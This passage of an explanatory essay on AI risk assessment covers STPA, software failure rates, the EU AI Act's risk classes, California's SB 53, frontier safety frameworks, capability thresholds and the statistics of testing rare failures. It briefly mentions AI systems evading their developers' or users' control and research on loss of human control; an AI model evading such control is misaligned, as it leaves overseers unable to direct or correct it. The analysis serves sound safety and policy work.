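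Other trials are smaller or narrower. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to analyse safety. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. These hazards arise in the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines how data scientists modify the language models in a product, and reports that language models are useful for working through the checklist of unsafe actions.

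In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give analysts prompts for finding ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. Their prompts do not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that change their own training, and they consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI at least as capable as people.

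It is harder to establish whether STPA finds more than older methods do. Leveson considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the best available. A qualified team there had used HAZOP, a standard technique that looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This is impressive, but HAZOP was already known to have missed the flaw, so STPA could only do as well or better on it. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had found the flaw.

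Leveson also reports that an STPA of a new naval vessel's positioning system was ignored, and that within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine in a way that sounded like one of the predicted scenarios. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because a list of several hundred scenarios will probably include something similar to the next accident.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

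Pumps of the same type break down at random times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of past breakdowns. They can also add a second pump as a backup. Neither approach works for systematic failures in software. If a program contains the wrong dose for a drug, a backup copy will give the same wrong dose.

The rate of wrong answers also depends on what people ask. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns the drug, so that 100 patients a year get the wrong dose. Then a newspaper praises the drug, and the share rises to one in 1,000. Now 10,000 patients a year get the wrong dose, although the program hasn't changed. An engineer who moved the program to another hospital could not assume the same failure rate, as she could with a pump.

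Leveson goes further and says that software does not "fail" unless the computer does. The software does what its developers intended, in circumstances they misunderstood or never considered.

Standards still have to specify when software is good enough for a dangerous job. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppose the health service adds a filter, an ordinary program, to block any reply that approves a dangerous combination of medicines. The filter's level depends on how far the analysts decide it has to reduce the risk. At SIL 1, a safety function that acts only occasionally may fail fewer than one in 10 times that it is needed. Each higher level divides this limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. A filter that has to stop more than 99 in 100 dangerous replies needs SIL 2.

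For random hardware failures, engineers can calculate from records whether a device meets the target. For software, the standard prescribes how the developers should work, with more rigorous methods at higher levels. This approach is usually called "Production Excellence" (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). A SIL 2 certificate for the filter would therefore mean that its developers had used methods that count as adequate for that target under the standard, not that anyone had counted the filter's failures.

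Leveson criticized this practice in her 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. She argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which careful programming does not correct. If nobody tells the filter's developers that aspirin is also dangerous with warfarin, they can write a flawless program that lets this combination through. Her main example is the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The assessors rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic, but improbable because the helicopter had backup hardware and rigorously developed software. An STPA of the same helicopter found realistic ways this loss could happen.

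Leveson concludes that levels of rigour have "no technical or scientific basis". That seems too strong, since reviews and tests do catch programming errors, and a standard can also demand care over requirements. She describes her evidence as anecdotal. But she has a good argument against treating a level of rigour as a measured probability.

Learned models make the problem worse. Khlaaf notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The chatbot's developers chose the training data, network size and training procedure, but none of them wrote down what it should say about warfarin, so nobody can find the mistake by reading the code. In 2023, many techniques engineers rely on for confidence in ordinary programs, such as mathematical proofs, had no mature equivalent for learned models.

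Khlaaf still wants the ordinary software around a model to be developed rigorously. In one study of vehicle software, an invalid number in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. She wants the same rigor for training data, with records of its origin and contents.

### Safety and the designer's intent

More broadly, Khlaaf complains that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. She thinks this confuses safety with "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. She sees alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, whereas safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that meets its requirements exactly.

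She gives two example requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake or swerve sharply. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of lorries would meet the system requirement but violate the safety requirement.

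Some alignment researchers would object that human values include not causing crashes, so a car that cuts in front of lorries is not aligned. Khlaaf replies that even a system built to well-intentioned specifications can cause unexpected harm, and somebody has to look for that harm separately. The case of the disabled rental cars supports her point, since the aim of stopping thieves was reasonable.

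The assessors need to know where people will use the system before they can look for harm. Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city in the snow. The health service might limit its chatbot to adults, to questions in English about common medicines, and to hours when a nurse is on duty.

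Khlaaf argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable without defined limits on its use, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. She proposes that assessors of an AI system state its application, then consider who uses it or is affected by it, how harm could reach them, which groups need protection, and which assets are at stake. STPA can start in the same way. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a self-driving bus, includes the operational design domain in its first step.

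A stated domain is useful only if something keeps the system inside it. A car can check whether it is on a motorway, but patients can type anything into a chatbot, which has to work out from the text whether a question is within its domain. If a father asks about his baby's fever, a chatbot meant for adults has to detect that the patient is a child, and it may fail to do so for the same reasons that it gives bad advice. In Leveson's terms, the age limit is another safety constraint, and the analysts have to ask how the service could fail to enforce it.

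Khlaaf still relies on likelihood, multiplying the probability of a hazard by its severity to get a risk index. She offers five categories of likelihood, from frequent to improbable. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. In her template, she rates this hazard as critical and probable but gives no data to support "probable". She describes determining such probabilities as an open problem outside the scope of the paper. Assessors can use the operational design domain to identify which situations to consider, but they still have no method for estimating likelihood, one of the two factors in the index.

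### Does a model have a risk of its own?

Many researchers test models before anyone has decided how to use them. Barrett and colleagues describe research that traces the loss of human control to dangerous capabilities and often proposes limiting them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise defines loss of control in terms of people's ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without mentioning a particular use.

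The argument for testing the model first is that some dangerous abilities remain wherever it is used. Suppose a model can write software that breaks into hospital computers. A railway company that uses the model to sell tickets may add a filter, but the ability is still there, and customers may find a way past the filter. The railway company probably has no experts who could test for the ability. The developer does, and it has to decide whether to release the model before it knows who the customers will be. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't take it back. This is why several developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

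Even if a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess, as Khlaaf argues, a tester can check for one particular ability without listing those uses. But a test for an ability, like a jailbreak score, does not show how much harm will follow, because that depends largely on the system around the model. An attacker can do less with a ticket-selling chatbot that can only look up trains than with an agent that has access to a company's servers.

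Much of the disagreement disappears if "hazard" and "risk" keep their separate meanings. In Guide 51's terms, a dangerous ability is a hazard, which a model can have before anybody uses it. The risk also depends on the probability of harm, which nobody can estimate without assuming something about the deployment. Even a model that anyone can download requires an assumption about use, though it has to be a very broad one.

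The two approaches also serve different purposes. Barrett and colleagues say their framework is meant to address how to keep control of more capable systems if they exist, not whether developers should train or release them. A developer deciding on a release therefore needs to test the model as well, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

### Deciding which hazard to treat first

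*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA at Massachusetts General Hospital to a highly automated form of radiotherapy in which staff make a new treatment plan at each session. It identified 119 control actions and 496 ways in which these could be unsafe. No hospital can deal with 496 problems at once, and a critic of STPA can fairly ask how to choose among them without likelihoods. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards and left that to people inside the companies, writing that estimates based on public documents would give a false impression of precision.

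Leveson proposes ranking hazards by severity and, in place of likelihood, by the strength of the possible controls. Severity comes from the losses, which the people affected rank by importance at the start. She suggests a four-level scale, illustrated here with the chatbot's advice on medicines.

| Level | What the controls can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Eliminate the cause | Nurses answer all questions about medicines |
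| 2 | Make the cause less common | The chatbot asks about other medicines first |
| 3 | Detect the problem and limit the damage | A pharmacist reads the day's conversations and telephones patients at risk |
| 4 (weakest) | Rely on training and procedures | The service teaches patients to read the leaflet in the packet |

A hazard that can kill people, and that the service controls only through training and procedures, would rank highest. Leveson admits that this assumes stronger controls make harm less likely, but she prefers that assumption to making up probabilities "out of thin air". The scale is also useful early in a project, when the designers can still change the system but have no records of how it behaves. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis she supervised at MIT, builds a similar measure into a risk matrix and calls it a proxy for probability.

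The strength of controls can be a poor proxy for likelihood, because it does not show how often a dangerous situation arises. Suppose the chatbot sometimes gives fatal advice to patients on warfarin and to patients who are about to go scuba diving, and the only control in both cases is a warning in a leaflet. The two hazards get the same rating, but patients mention warfarin in 5,000 conversations a year and diving in five. The service may not know how often the chatbot gets either subject wrong, but unless it is far worse on diving, the service should address warfarin first. Leveson is right that the likelihood of an accident is often impossible to predict accurately, but it may be easy to count how often the dangerous situation arises.

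Foote and colleagues ranked their 496 unsafe actions another way, by whether the hospital's existing checks would detect them. They set aside 257 that the checks would probably catch and looked for remedies for the other 239. This gave them a manageable list, but it assumed that the checks would work, and a worst-case analysis is supposed to avoid that assumption. The most common causes were forgetting a step, rushing and lack of training. The hospital responded with more training, a team meeting before each treatment and more supervision by physicists. It made these changes during the analysis, so Foote and colleagues could not measure whether the changes reduced errors.

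## Risk judged by severity first

A doctor on the health service's safety board can say within a minute that a fatal overdose is worse than a rash, but finding out how often the chatbot causes either could require years of hospital records. It is therefore practical to judge severity first and estimate probability only for dangers severe enough to justify the work.

There is also a moral argument for putting severity first, since many people think that some harms are wrong however rarely they happen. A hospital that secretly filmed patients undressing could not defend itself by showing that hardly anyone watched the films. Global or permanent accidents also leave no chance to learn and improve, whereas aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people learned from accidents.

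Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe a "severity-first" approach in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A regulator judges how severe the possible harm is, sets a severity cut-off, and considers probability only for systems above it. They argue that the AI Act works this way, although Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity without putting either first.

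### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission describes four levels of risk in the EU's AI Act. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers will have to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Disclosure rules cover some other systems, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no rules for the rest, which the Commission says is the vast majority of AI in use.

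The European Commission's *Article 6* text classes AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law already requires an outside inspection. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

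Answering questions about hay fever is not on the list, though a medical chatbot might still be high-risk by the first route if it counts as a medical device. But if a health service used its chatbot to decide which patients qualify for a public benefit, that use would be on the list, because it evaluates people's eligibility for essential support. How often the chatbot made mistakes would not affect the classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Adding a human supervisor does not change that purpose, so the system would stay on the list.

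Few of these high-risk rules have any force yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, which take account of the July 2026 amendments:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure rules | 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for some existing systems |
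| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

At the end of 2026, a European health service that uses a chatbot has to make sure patients know they are talking to a machine. The Act's requirement for a risk management system does not yet apply to the chatbot, even if it is high-risk.

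### Does the Act really put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that a law based purely on expected harm would differ from the AI Act. One of their examples is Article 5(1)(h), which bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. A typical system films a crowd and compares each face with a watch list. The ban applies regardless of how often the software picks out the wrong person, and Gasiola and colleagues conclude that it is based only on how severely such surveillance interferes with rights such as privacy.

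This example is weaker than it looks, because a rule can leave out probability even if its drafters considered it. A drink-driving law applies to a driver who would have got home safely, but lawmakers set the limit partly because drunk drivers crash so often. The harm from live face recognition may also not be improbable. If scanning someone's face itself interferes with privacy, it harms everyone who walks past the camera.

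The exceptions also show that the Act does not judge systems by severity alone. It bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion may be just as great. Gasiola and colleagues therefore combine severity with two balancing tests. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose, then weigh the reduction in risk that a rule would bring against its burden on companies and authorities. The harm outweighs any purpose only when a system damages the core of a fundamental right.

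Some of the bans do mention probability. One covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, if the system "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues treat likelihood here as a secondary question, considered after severity. But the text places the two conditions side by side, and a judge who requires both will reach the same verdict whichever is considered first.

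Annex III is better evidence. The listed uses, such as marking exams, assessing asylum claims and scoring people for credit, can all change the course of a person's life. A system intended for one of them is high-risk by default, and nobody has to estimate how often it does harm, so companies hardly need to consider probability when they apply the list. Officials do have to consider it when they extend the list, because the Commission can add a use only if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there.

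Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues think probability comes in here, because a system that is unlikely to interfere with anyone's rights may leave the high-risk class. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions about its task, with no separate assessment of whether its risk is significant.

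| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Marking documents as more or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
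| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant law for an official | Recommending a decision in the case |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. A company also cannot avoid the rules by splitting one decision-making system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together.

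Under this reading, a company could not get an exemption by proving that its system rarely makes mistakes, because the conditions concern how much the system influences a decision about somebody. If the final guidelines keep this approach and the courts accept it, the Act will rely even less on probability than Gasiola and colleagues suggest. "Purpose-first" might then describe the Act better, since severity matters mainly because lawmakers used it to choose the purposes on the list.

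Any severity cut-off can also miss harms that are small but common. If a chatbot made a million patients slightly more anxious, no single case would look serious. Gasiola and colleagues give a similar example, in which social media posts each affect a user's mental health a little. A regulator can judge the total effect on the population instead, but then has to know roughly how many people the system affects, which is partly a question of probability.

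### Risk hacking

The Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that would bear the cost of a high rating. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the interpretation of risk that puts its system in the lowest class.

For example, a company might treat probability purely as a frequency and conclude that a harm nobody has recorded has a probability of zero, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. If the chatbot's supplier used to phone patients a week after their conversations, it could stop calling, and its estimate of the injury rate would fall even though patients were no safer. A company could also report the lowest figure in its range of uncertainty, or give the chance of harm per conversation when the chance per year would look much worse. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several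 interpretations, so that a flattering estimate appears alongside the others.

They don't describe any company that has done this, and with the high-risk duties a year or more away, companies have had less reason to try. Under the Commission's draft, manipulating numbers also wouldn't help a company get an Annex III exemption, because the exemption doesn't depend on a number. But a company could still misdescribe its system. Suppose a program ranks patients by how much they need home care, and its supplier says it only prepares files for a nurse. The draft would not accept ranking as preparation, but an inspector would have to check what the program actually does to notice the problem. The inspector could start with the provider's own assessment, which Article 6 requires any provider claiming the exemption to document before selling the system and hand over on request.

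Numerical estimates of risk would matter again after a system is classified. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and a provider that can choose how to measure that risk has a good chance of finding it acceptable.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack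 or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law sets no minimum probability, but the word "foreseeable" helps exclude far-fetched cases. If the law considered only severity, it could cover almost any program, because people with enough imagination can connect almost any program to a disaster. A foreseeable event can still be unlikely, as when a landlord foresees a fire in a building that will probably never burn.

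A chatbot that injured ten patients a year for ten years would injure 100 people without meeting this definition, because the injuries would not come from a single incident. A faulty update that injured 130 patients in a few weeks would probably not meet it either, since wrong advice about medicines is not one of the three kinds of incident. The AI Act also gives severity a leading role, but it counts different harms as severe. It covers software that unfairly rejects job applicants, although nobody dies and the loss to each applicant may be modest.

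SB 53 also leaves much to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that makes vague promises may be hard to fine.

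### From catastrophe to capability

A developer can test whether its model helps a beginner with a dangerous task, but not whether the model will one day contribute to 50 deaths. Developers therefore start with an outcome they consider intolerable, such as a deliberate epidemic, and ask what a model would have to be able to do to make that outcome much easier to cause. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the promised safeguards are due when a model reaches it.

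*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the first three such policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. All three focused on a few severe dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. The companies seemed to set their thresholds mostly by whether a model could cause large-scale harm, often without considering how likely it was to do so.

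The companies have since revised these policies. OpenAI's April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It set two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", for each danger it tracked. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic linked its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

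Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how this can work. One of the company's thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one test before the release, some people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help, while others had only the internet. The test results did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model with the stricter safeguards, including better protection against theft and filters for dangerous questions about weapons.

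Anthropic made this decision without an estimate of how many people want to build such a weapon or how likely they are to ask Claude. It also treated doubt about the test results as a reason for more protection, which fits the idea that a severe enough harm justifies precautions before anyone knows its probability.

### Harm compared with what?

Like Anthropic's jailbreak scores, tests of this kind measure what a model adds to existing tools. The extra harm that results is called marginal risk. Its size depends on the baseline, the tools that testers compare the model with.

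Suppose testers give beginners a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and 40% of those who use a new model complete it. The testers also try three other sets of tools.

| Tools without the new model | Beginners who complete the task | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 10% | 30 percentage points |
| Web search | 20% | 20 percentage points |
| A rival's downloadable model | 35% | 5 percentage points |

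If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that adds more than 10 points, the new model needs them under the first two baselines but not under the third.

There is a good case for the third baseline. If anyone can download the rival's model, keeping the new one off the market will not stop many attackers and will deny the public its benefits. But if every developer reasons this way, the danger can grow without any of them breaking a promise. If attackers succeed 10% of the time with textbooks, six releases that each add 5 points to the success rate with the best available model would raise it to 40%. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

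A fixed baseline prevents this. For its "High" level in biology, OpenAI's 2025 framework compared models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. SB 53 is similar. It excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many purposes). A developer in California therefore can't argue under that exclusion that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. But a fixed baseline gets less realistic every year, and eventually developers will no longer be able to use it to judge what difference a particular release would make.

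A moving baseline is better for deciding whether to release one more AI system, but a government that wants to know how much protection hospitals need should use a fixed baseline or measure the total danger.

### A capability is not a risk

Because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself, Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Computing power is a cruder proxy still. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, because models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable. Koessler and colleagues would give each measure a different job:

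| Type of threshold | Example | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁵ operations in training | Pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | A beginner can complete a dangerous task with the model's help | Trigger extra safeguards |
| Risk | In American aviation, at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours | Decide how much danger is acceptable, and so where the other thresholds belong |

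They object to relying on capability thresholds alone mainly because nobody can tell whether the thresholds are in the right place. A company might set its threshold for cyberattacks where the danger is still tiny and its threshold for biological weapons where the danger is already large, yet the two would look equally strict on paper. If the company first decided how many deaths or how much damage it would accept, it could set both thresholds at the same level of risk.

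An invented example shows how to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. A government decides to tolerate at most one extra hospital shutdown every ten years caused by beginners using an AI model. Analysts think that 200 beginners a year would try, and that the model's safeguards would stop nine in ten of them. To stay within the government's limit, the remaining 20 can succeed at most 0.1 times a year in total, or once in 200 attempts. A model therefore crosses the capability threshold if it lets beginners succeed more often than that, which testers could check on a copy of a hospital's network.

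But the analysts had to guess how many people would try. If the true number is 2,000, the threshold should be one success in 2,000 attempts, and a model that passed the test could cause ten times as much harm as the government meant to allow. Defenders of capability thresholds can point to this problem, because testers can measure what a model does today, whereas estimates of the resulting harm depend on the behaviour of people nobody can observe. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, and describe current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. They also worry that a strict limit on risk would tempt companies to produce low estimates, which is a form of risk hacking.

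They recommend a compromise in which companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. One advantage is that a company has to state how much risk it will accept before it knows the results. Otherwise, a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable.

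This seems right, because setting a capability threshold involves a judgement about acceptable risk. Anyone who sets it at one success in 200 attempts rather than one in 20 has accepted some danger, even if they haven't worked out how much. In conventional risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse anything. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that safety practices for the most advanced models often don't fit such established methods.

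Company policies are especially weak on this point. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. The scores involve judgement, and one of the researchers was also the lead author of the proposal behind the criteria. The scores also measure only what companies have written, so a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice. But outsiders would have trouble confirming this without a stated limit to check the company's decisions against.

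### Who decides what is acceptable

In other industries, regulators often set or recommend risk limits. For nuclear plants in Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, industries commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to experiment with such limits now, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them because the public bears much of the harm.

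Members of the UK Parliament reached a similar view in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, all of which the committee wants the government to close. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee says the government, which answers to Parliament and can draw on advice from researchers and industry, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced models, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test them.

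A government could define unacceptable harms fairly quickly, as California did with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but deciding how much risk of those harms to accept would take longer. Koessler and colleagues point out that someone has to weigh the harm against the benefits of AI, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. The government would also have to say what the limit applies to. If it allowed each model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, ten models would together have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and the total risk would keep rising with each new model unless the government limited that too.

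## Whether a learned model's failure rate can be measured

A limit such as one catastrophe per 10,000 years is useful only if somebody can find out whether an AI system meets it. The obvious way to test the health service's chatbot is to run many conversations and count the dangerous answers. But the service first has to choose a unit to count, because the chatbot's probability of causing harm can be tiny or close to one depending on that choice.

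### Per conversation or per year

If the chatbot seriously injures one patient per million conversations, the probability p that a given conversation leads to an injury is 0.000001. The probability that n independent conversations all end without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one injury is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. With 10 million conversations a year, np is 10, and the probability of at least one injury in a year is 1 − e⁻¹⁰.

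| Unit | Expected injuries | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One day | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| One month | 0.83 | 57% |
| One year | 10 | 99.995% |

This chatbot is extremely unlikely to injure anyone in a given conversation but almost certain to injure someone over a year, so its supplier and a critic could truthfully describe its risk very differently. A patient deciding whether to ask it a question needs the figure per conversation, while the health service needs the figure per year because it has to treat the injured and decide whether to keep the chatbot running.

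Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that rain is 40% likely at any given moment, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point during the day.

The expected number of events is also easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives an average of one harmful answer a day. The probability of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days bring more than one and others bring none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and, in a footnote, treats that probability as roughly 1.

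### What a clean test can rule out

The health service found no dangerous answers in its 100,000 test conversations. The injury rate may still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be before such a clean test would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the highest unsurprising rate is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the chatbot, the bound is 3 in 100,000 conversations, or 300 serious injuries a year.

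The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests this size would find no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance would also depend on what was known before the test.

The bound also differs from a best guess. Statisticians who use Bayes' theorem and start by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely will estimate about 1 in 100,000, or 100 injuries a year. Another common method adds half a failure to the count, which gives 50 injuries a year. The data are the same, so the results differ only because of the assumptions.

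To get the upper bound down to ten injuries a year, the service would need 3 million test conversations without a failure. A doctor checking one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. The chatbot would also have to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that injured ten patients a year would pass only 5% of the time, and even one that injured a single patient a year would fail about a quarter of the time. With one failure in the 3 million conversations, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/n, or 16 injuries a year.

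### Why testing falls short for critical software

Safety engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli accepted that a program is either correct or incorrect, but modelled its failures as chance events. How often an unchanging fault causes a failure depends on the inputs, as with the program that contained a wrong dose.

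They considered a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The program handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so its chance of failing on each one must be below about 3 in a million billion. A program that just met the requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

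Engineers can try to shorten the wait by repairing each fault they find and projecting the improvement forward, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the flight control requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

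*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing faults improves a program's reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, reaching an average time to failure of 289 units of running time meant running the program for 22 times that long, and reaching an average of 1,054 meant running it for 70 times that long. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and engineers can be confident that it hasn't only after running the program for a long time again.

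Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate the highest levels of reliability for complex software. They did not think the targets were too strict, since a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also contains a warning that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

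One injury per million conversations is a much easier target than these. Butler and Finelli accepted that even extreme reliability can be measured if a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can test it quickly. This is partly true of a chatbot, because the service could run thousands of test conversations at once. But someone also has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than producing it. A second AI model could check the answers, but if it missed half of the dangerous ones, the bound after a test that found no failures would double to 6/n.

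### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars also rely on learned models, and a crash is easier to recognise than a bad medical answer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

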